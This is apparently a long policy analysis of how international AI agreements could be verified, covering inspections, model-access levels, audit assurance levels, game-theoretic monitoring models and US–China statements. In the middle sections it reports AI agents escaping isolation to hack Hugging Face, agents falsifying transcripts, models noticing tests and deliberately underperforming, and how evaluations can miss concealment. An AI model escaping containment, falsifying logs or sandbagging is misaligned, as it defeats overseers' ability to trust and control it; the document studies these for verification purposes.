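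Even a simple sensor can reveal more than the agreement requires. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of AI models and even their weights. A host might therefore refuse a probe like theirs, which took ten million readings a second. But their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so the parties could agree on a slower probe, which would probably expose less.

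## Site inspections, interviews and access to models

Most of the devices described above need somebody to install them, check them for tampering and make sure the building has no unmonitored connection. Once inside, inspectors can also count chips, question staff and examine models.

### Inspecting a data center

Besides checking a site's chips against the registry, an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their rated speed to find the most computing the site could do. A hardware count doesn't show how the chips have been used, so Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. In a chip factory, inspectors could estimate maximum output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, and take half-finished chips to check for agreed security features.

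A host could change the hardware between routine visits, so inspectors would need to leave seals behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and its inspectors check them for damage when they return. In a data center, a seal could show that somebody had opened a server cabinet or rewired a network connection, but not what software was running. Seals would suit Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit the connections between groups of 128 chips, because that limit depends on visible wiring. Legitimate repairs would also break seals. At the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate given earlier, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year.

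Stationing inspectors on site full-time eliminates the unmonitored periods between visits. The START I treaty allowed this at certain weapons facilities, and the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. It takes about five people to fill one post around the clock, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of the 96 data centers in Epoch AI's survey would require a staff of roughly 960.

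Challenge inspections are for sites the host has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used this power. It may still deter violations, but nobody knows how a government would react if inspectors arrived at a sensitive military site. States are probably also reluctant to demand an inspection because doing so is close to a public accusation. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, could approve searches. This would protect hosts from harassment and might also reduce the risk of a tip-off from local officials.

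The notice period matters more for chips than for a chemical plant. A standard server holds eight H100s, so 1,000 H100s fill 125 servers, which a host could probably truck away overnight. It could not easily remove the power and cooling equipment, so inspectors might find a suspicious building but no proof. The verifier may also know only roughly where to look. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers.

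Existing inspection systems have rules to protect secrets. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), IAEA inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, and the host's officials may accompany them. States can also reject individual inspectors. Visitors to the most secret US government facilities hand over their electronic devices and stay with an escort. A data center could easily adopt all these rules for a hardware count. They fit a challenge inspection less well, because negotiating a route through the building gives the host time to hide things.

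### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know about violations that leave no trace in the hardware. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear. How well whistleblower programs work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, while the effectiveness of interviews depends on whether the accomplices can lie undetected.

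The formula for random spot checks also gives the chance that at least one person reports a violation. If each person who knows of it has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, that chance is 10 percent for a project of 10 people, 63 percent for 100 and 95 percent for 300. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is too optimistic for a secret state project, because the host would choose people for their loyalty and they would all fear the same punishment.

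Rewards and protection can make each person more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Three people shared $83 million for reporting that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds. Money alone would be less likely to persuade someone whose government could imprison their relatives, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whole family. Regular interviews with all relevant staff would also help, because anyone who reported something would not stand out.

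The host might insist that one of its officials attend each interview, to guard against misconduct by interviewers. An employee who wanted to report a violation would then have to accuse the government in front of its representative. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would treat even a weak signal from a polygraph as a reason to investigate further.

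AI may gradually make people less useful as sources. A project that used to need 300 researchers might need 10 when AI systems do most of the work, and the chance that at least one of them would report it would then fall from 95 to 10 percent.

### Checking research itself

An agreement that limits compute might also restrict research, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Scher catalogs 28 ways to check such a restriction, without deciding which research the restriction should cover. Eight are aimed at secret projects and twelve at organizations that have declared themselves. Five deal with the use of known chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

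Monitoring compute is a poor way to detect small experiments. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. Even the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would monitor clusters above 16 H100s, could miss experiments that small. Scher therefore expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret research.

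Researchers working in secret would still have difficulty using what they discovered. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to test its ideas on a large cluster. If the verifier monitors the large clusters, it can review the code for each training run and ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This would not stop a host that also had a large hidden data center.

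For declared organizations, Scher's first choice is an AI system that reads code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only suspected violations, followed by full-time human auditors. Automated review could expose much less to foreign inspectors, but the host would have to prove that the system had read all the code, and the verifier would have to be sure that nobody could trick the system. A host might more readily agree to keep records and hand over selected ones on request, but this would give weaker evidence. At least five employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no banned research was under way. This would cost little, but a competent cheater could easily evade it.

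Some other proposals would be much more intrusive for individual researchers. They include monitoring software on work devices and secure offices where personal phones are forbidden. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression.

The priorities in the catalog come from precedent and an informal weighing of costs and benefits, not from trials. Scher estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but describes this estimate as speculative.

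### Grades of access to a model

An agreement might require a developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it controls the model properly. How much an examiner can establish depends on the access the developer grants. The table follows the types of access described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) and by Charnock and colleagues.

| Access | What an examiner can establish | What it exposes |
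|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released product does when asked | Nothing new |
| Private interface to unreleased versions, with safeguards switched off | Whether ordinary tests bring out dangerous abilities | Unreleased abilities, and possibly the model's written reasoning |
| Fine-tuning, with samples of internal logs | Whether extra training brings out hidden abilities, and whether the developer's own tests took place as described | Some training methods, test results and company records |
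| Weights and internal signals | Whether the model's internal workings fit its outward behavior | The product itself, if anyone copies the weights |
| Embedded evaluator | How the company uses, monitors and restricts its models in practice | Potentially anything an employee in a similar job could see or overhear |

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off can reveal abilities that its refusals hide. A model that refuses to write a cyberattack may still be able to write one, and a thief or a careless employee could remove the safeguards. Fine-tuning the model is a more thorough test, because a small amount of extra training can restore behavior that the developer had suppressed.

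An embedded evaluator gets access to staff and working systems as well as to the model. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists internal models, logs, processes and communication channels as parts of this access. Anthropic has given such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI's first agreements with four assessors fall short of this level of access.

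Deep access can be safer on site than remotely. A remote examiner needs login credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the weights or tamper with the model. On site, the company can supply the computers, log everything the examiner does and check what leaves the building. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way, in locked rooms with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems.

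### Two investigations from inside

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Charnock and colleagues report that the examiner found several previously unknown flaws, and that some of the agents' activity was not being monitored at all. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

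The flaws were in Anthropic's own systems, so an examiner who could only query a finished model would almost certainly have missed them, though nobody ran the same test from outside for comparison.

The other investigation followed a real incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so interviews with its staff at the time would not have revealed the break-in.

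OpenAI then invited in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. They had planned two days on site but made three visits totaling six days, because their early reports raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and what was missing. They searched about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning on the second visit and had about 1,300 on the third.

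On the third visit they added a search for tampering and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, which their first search for deception had missed. All the falsifications they found were small trials of the technique, and they saw no sign of large-scale use. They got the extra data and added the new search at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Either way, a verifier who had received one set of logs by email would probably have trusted records that were partly false.

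They also measured how complete the data was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages, from a board the agents had used to communicate, to their authors. They traced 99 to agents in their transcripts but found the exact action for only 93. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board activity, but were missing a little under 10 percent of the activity itself.

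Although the investigators worked on site, they could not run the main model involved, which outside testers can often do with the models they examine. OpenAI also ended the period under review on July 13, before agents broke into its own infrastructure. It described later events in a separate report, which the investigators did not check. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since listed what a full investigation would need, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews and searches of the training data.

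### Why a clean test can mislead

Passing a test is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a forbidden ability, and that safe models pass the test 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 3 percent. If a dangerous model can detect testing and suppress the ability, so that it passes 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17 percent.

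Models sometimes notice when they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. OpenAI also found that its Astra model, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. The finding does not show that the model does this unprompted.

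Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe problems in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model strongly tended to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Scher concludes that test scores can justify further investigation but cannot settle whether a developer has complied.

Examiners can reduce the problem by testing versions of the model saved during training. A bad tendency may be visible halfway through training and then stop being visible because the model has learned to word its reasoning more innocently. An examiner who sees only the final version would miss the tendency.

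The host might also submit one model and use another. The signed reports and hashes described earlier could link the tested model to the one running in a data center. If these are not available, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the two models. For a public service, an examiner could in principle send both models the same questions and compare their answers. This would not work for a secret model, because the examiner would have no second set of answers. Even if the host is honest, a result can go out of date within days or weeks, as developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

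Testing before release can come too late as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use a model internally long before the public sees it. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the company sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model secretly working against it:

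- training did not reward such behavior
- strong tests found no tendency toward it
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- monitors would detect reasoning about it

A test of the finished model mainly addresses the second claim. Checking the others requires training records, internal logs and access to the monitors. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports it. The attack took place during internal testing, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved.

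### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and the co-authors come from more than 20 other organizations.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access needed | What it could still miss |
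|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Private interface to several versions of a model, some internal documents and interviews | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Deeper model access, samples of logs, compute records, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
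| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, and collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

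At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3, the auditor should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect that when the stakes are very high, a party who believes the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3.

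Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly with an agreement between the United States and China in mind, and they call its result "treaty-grade". In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The two investigations described above are hard to place on this scale. METR's examiner at Anthropic saw working systems that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see, but only for three weeks and in one area. At OpenAI, the investigators had more than a thousand internal transcripts but no access to the main model. An "embedded" evaluator can therefore provide less assurance than the term suggests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few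 resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

### Espionage, cost and dependence on the host

There is a strong case for placing examiners inside a company when a rule concerns how the company behaves. Whether it monitors its agents, follows up warnings or tests models honestly depends on systems that change constantly and that outsiders can't easily reproduce. People on site can also pursue unexpected findings, as the investigators at OpenAI did. But examiners alone can't provide very high assurance. AAL-4 also relies on checks built into hardware, and examiners in a declared laboratory would not find a hidden laboratory, however many of them there were.

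The main security objection is that an examiner might steal secrets or learn them by accident. Evaluators may overhear conversations, and staff may tell them things they would not write down. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, separate work areas and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

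This is persuasive for an American evaluator at an American company, because both are subject to the same courts. It is much less persuasive for an inspector from a rival state, who could take secrets home and face no penalty there. Rival states would probably have to use inspectors whom both sides had approved, limit them to narrow questions, or leave the most sensitive reading to automated tools. Each of these would reduce what the inspectors could discover.

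Cost is a weaker objection. The 10,000 H100s in a 10-megawatt data center would cost $300 million at $30,000 each, so a $3 million annual audit would come to 1 percent of that. The shortage of qualified people is more serious, since few organizations can do this work and evaluators may have to give up other research. AI can help, but it creates new problems. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company to have AI agents read the transcripts. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

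The hardest problem to fix is that examiners depend on the host. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced its editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

A broader pilot had similar limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers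 could not know whether a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

A treaty or law could give examiners a right of access, the freedom to choose their own samples, and payment from an independent source. Brundage and colleagues already require independent payment at AAL-3. These changes would make the findings more credible, but they would remove the protections that persuaded companies to join the pilots. A host would have to agree to publication before it knew what the examiners would find.

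## Formal models of how much monitoring an agreement can bear

Game theorists study how much monitoring an agreement can bear by comparing what each side gains from keeping it, breaking it or never signing it.

### Two requirements

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals spend heavily on weapons to reach an outcome they could have negotiated without the expense. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that hosts refuse to give verifiers enough access to remove this fear because access that reveals cheating often reveals military weaknesses too.

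In their model, monitoring has to meet two requirements. It must detect secret arming often enough that the host prefers to comply. It must also not teach the verifier so much that attacking, or building up its own forces, becomes better than keeping the deal. In a simplified version, the host complies if p, the chance of detection, is at least G/(G + L), the threshold described earlier, where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L the loss from being caught. The verifier's side adds two quantities:

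- V, the value of the deal to the verifier
- E, the verifier's gain from exploiting everything that perfect monitoring would reveal

If exposure rises in proportion to p, the verifier can gain p × E by exploiting what it has learned. A deal then requires:

G/(G + L) ≤ p ≤ V/E

Suppose G = 3, L = 2 and V = 4. The host complies only if p is at least 60 percent. If E = 5, the verifier keeps the deal if p is at most 80 percent, so any level from 60 to 80 percent works. If E = 8, the upper limit drops to 50 percent and no deal is possible. At 55 percent, for example, the host would cheat and the verifier would exploit what it had learned.

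If monitoring revealed only whether the host was complying, E would be zero and there would be no upper limit on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible, even if cheating would quickly produce a decisive weapon. A strong temptation to cheat therefore rules out a deal only when the monitoring needed to deter it exposes too much.

A deal can also work without the host's cooperation if the verifier's own satellites and spies already detect enough. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They reached no similar deal on armies or aircraft. Britain believed inspections could work, but in 1932 its Admiralty warned that they might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material. The warning appears in internal cabinet papers, so it was probably a real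 fear and not just a negotiating excuse.

Better-designed monitoring can also make a deal possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. In the notation above, the sensor lowered E while keeping p high enough.

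These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman explain them in hindsight. Nobody has measured E for an AI data center.

### Exposure in a data center

How much information monitoring exposes depends partly on which other secrets are kept at the monitored site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Records of its chips and their use could show how quickly a state can mobilize compute and where its bottlenecks are. Even a series of narrow compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

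Daley also warns that the AI systems that help a verifier find violations will help it infer secrets, including from data it stored years earlier. Better analysis could therefore make a deal harder to reach if it improved spying more than detection. Daley proposes letting the host check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley doubts that this shows the approach would hold up against a state.

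*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more optimistically that an agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could succeed even if its monitoring exposed more than the parties would like. This makes sense if both sides see a race as disastrous, because V would be larger, giving the verifier more reason to keep the deal. But a secret lead in superintelligence might also be worth far more to a cheater. If G rose from 3 to 18 in the example, the host would comply only if p were at least 90 percent.

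### Why a pause gets harder to monitor

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long two countries could sustain a pause in frontier AI. Its motivating example is Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower stop improving their AI models but continue safety research and keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

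A secret program that started later in the pause would have more chips and would catch up sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months for a program that starts after one year and 5.7 months for one that starts after two, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own program.

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month while a country is cheating. The chance of catching the cheater within a window of w months is:

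1 − e^(−mw)

If the window halves, m has to double to give the same chance of detection.

To find the m that deters cheating, Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while its rival advances. A cheater caught in time ends up in the open race. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, and successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than racing. Cheating therefore has no advantage over complying when its chance of success is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. The verifier needs at least a 32 percent chance of detection, which requires m to be at least 0.383/w.

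Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Before monitoring, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so it will accept an m of at most 0.0556. The m needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when w = 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

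| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country (limit 1.5) | Can cooperation continue? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

In this example, the window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Even before then, cooperation is possible but not certain, because a race in which neither side trusts the other is also a stable outcome. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

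| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

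The model's range ends at 31.8 months, after which too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret program to catch up.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on assumed values for survival, strategic control and the cost of monitoring. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the first two. If a cheater's compute keeps growing while the frontier stays still, the time to respond shrinks, and this general result depends less on these assumptions.

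One important assumption is that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated throughout the 36-month pause would pass the leader's frozen models, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. If being first to reach that level is what matters, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive.

Another assumption is that the leader would carry out its threat to restart after catching the follower. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so detection would not deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, restarting becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. Greater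 fear of AI can therefore make a pause more attractive but also harder to enforce, because the leader's threat to restart is less credible.

How fast the window shrinks also depends on where the cheater gets its chips. Gan assumes that a secret program's research capacity grows with the country's compute. If a registry kept new chips out of secret programs, the window would shrink much more slowly, if at all. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert Chinese project could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute before the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

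Gan's model better describes a country that suddenly redirects its declared data centers. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a similar criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the compute that builds up under Plan A "dry tinder". A limit on new chips would address this danger directly, but the parties would lose the ordinary uses of those chips.

### How much detection is enough

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example, but many governments would probably reject it as too low. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target of about 90 percent for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. To reach 90 percent within 12 months, Gan's verifier would need about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many as deterrence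 requires. The burden on each country would then be 5.2, more than three times its limit.

The choice of standard is partly political. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

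How much monitoring a state needs also depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a ban on superintelligence but leaves out verification. If both states fear losing control of AI strongly enough, they pause because racing offers no meaningful gain. At some lower levels of fear, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do so. Verification could help most in these cases.

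*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. According to the paper, agreements based on verification should be fairly stable because a defector would struggle to build a large lead, provided nobody has compromised the verification.

### The cost of false alarms

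Gan assumes that every finding is true, and Coe and Vaynman's main model also has no false alarms. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post whose author has no formal training in game theory, includes false alarms in a simple model of an AI developer deciding whether to join an agreement. In this model, the penalty for cheating has to be large enough to deter violations but small enough that honest developers will join despite the risk of being punished by mistake.

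In the post's example, a cheater has a 50 percent chance of punishment and an honest developer has a 6 percent chance. On a scale where membership is worth 0.48, any penalty between 1.02 and 4.67 would deter cheating and still persuade honest developers to join. Raising the honest developer's risk narrows this range from both ends, and with the other numbers unchanged, the range disappears at about 19 percent.

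False alarms are especially damaging if one alarm ends the agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyzes a rule under which everyone cooperates until the first alarm and never afterward. If there were a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, an agreement with this rule would have about a 52 percent chance of collapsing within three years, even if nobody cheated. The paper does not measure detection probabilities for AI, so it cannot show whether such a rule would work in practice.

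### Ranking by money or by secrets

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm it does to security. Coe and Vaynman do the opposite, because they think the budget for inspectors is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming or war.

Estimates for AI suggest that Coe and Vaynman are closer to the truth about the financial cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, more than the 0.8 assigned to its entire development program. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If this is even roughly right, financial cost alone would not end a pause after 18.9 months.

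Gan's high cost is easier to defend if it also includes the harm from exposed secrets. If a host considered the exposure as costly as the monitoring, its total cost would double, and in Gan's example cooperation would be impossible from the start. Doubling the cost still understates the problem, because exposure also gives the verifier a reason to break the deal. The parties could share equipment costs, but subsidizing the host would not remove the verifier's knowledge of the host's weaknesses.

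The two models can therefore rank the same mechanisms in opposite orders. The ratings below are judgments based on the mechanisms' designs, not results from either model.

| Mechanism | If money is the main limit | If exposure is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good, where the satellites already exist | Good, because the host reveals little that is new |
| Full list of chip locations | Good, because declarations are cheap | Poor, if an enemy could use the list to choose targets |
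| Inspectors reading raw activity logs | Good, because the logs already exist | Poor, if the chips also do secret work |
| Boundary tap with a jointly guarded cluster | Poor, because both sides must build and guard it | Good, if the verifier sees only hashes and a pass or fail |

Gan's model adds speed as a reason to prefer one mechanism over another. A power sensor that detects training within minutes leaves the leader almost the whole window to respond. But in Gan's example, needing two months to restart shortens the period of possible cooperation by eight months, so a faster sensor would achieve little if governments spent those months arguing over what it had found.

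## What governments and developers have said they would accept

Coe and Vaynman, like Gan, had to assume how much monitoring a country would tolerate. Governments and AI companies have since made relevant public statements, most of them after July 2026, but few have named a verification mechanism.

These statements commit their speakers to different degrees. A formal agreement, in which both sides put the same promise in writing, is the strongest commitment, followed by an official statement from one government and then a proposal by a company executive. A text by outside experts commits no government or company. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because it can mean refusal, indecision or that nobody asked. Specific promises also commit a speaker more than general statements do. Anyone can later see whether a company admitted auditors as it promised, but a president's statement that guardrails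 are needed doesn't commit the government to any particular action.

### The United States

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The system would use AI to check on biology, rather than verify AI itself. The proposal was still a change of direction for the United States, which rejected a draft verification protocol for the convention in 2001. The system's intrusiveness would depend on what data it used. Analyzing scientific papers and trade records would require almost nothing of a host country, while collecting laboratory records would be closer to an inspection.

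The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. This refusal would rule out an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not an arrangement like New START, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's sites without involving an international agency.

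Trump's objection to slowing down is more fundamental. In September 2026, when AI executives were calling for slower development, he argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins". Leicht and Singer conclude that he is not interested in pacing.

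Trump's argument assumes that only American companies would slow down. If China accepted the same limit and the United States could verify its compliance, the limit would no longer help China catch up. This might satisfy someone who mainly fears being overtaken, but it would not satisfy someone who expects to win, because the leader gives something up even under an equal limit. Trump has expressed both views, so his statements do not show whether better verification would change his mind.

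### China

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, China's Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Both were reacting to the proposed slowdown and to Amodei's argument, reported by ABC News, that the United States should slow China's progress and keep restricting its purchases of the most advanced AI chips. Beijing probably saw this as a request to accept limits and monitoring while remaining short of chips. In its quoted reply, the ministry rejected a slowdown on Amodei's terms but did not mention a verification mechanism, so the reply provides almost no evidence about whether China would accept inspections.

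*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing professes concern about AI safety but opposes rules that might keep it behind the United States. A government with that priority would probably object more to a cap on computing capacity than to inspectors counting its chips, unless the count revealed how far behind it was.

China's official AI governance plans support testing and information sharing, but they don't offer foreign inspectors access to data centers or models. President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which fits China's complaints about American chip controls. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li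 Qiang presented in July 2025, calls for countries to share information about AI threats and prepare emergency responses.

Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing on September 15, 2026 that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. Because he is no longer ambassador, his remark does not commit the Chinese government, but it suggests that people close to it can openly support talks.

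### The incident channel

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends building on this agreement with an official dialogue about other military uses of AI.

The current US-China talks on AI safety go back to a May 2026 summit in Beijing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed there to start a new round of talks, while Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the idea without formalizing it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* helps explain the difference by reporting that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit but Washington issued no matching statement.

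On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's official account of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not address the proposal. Six days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November.

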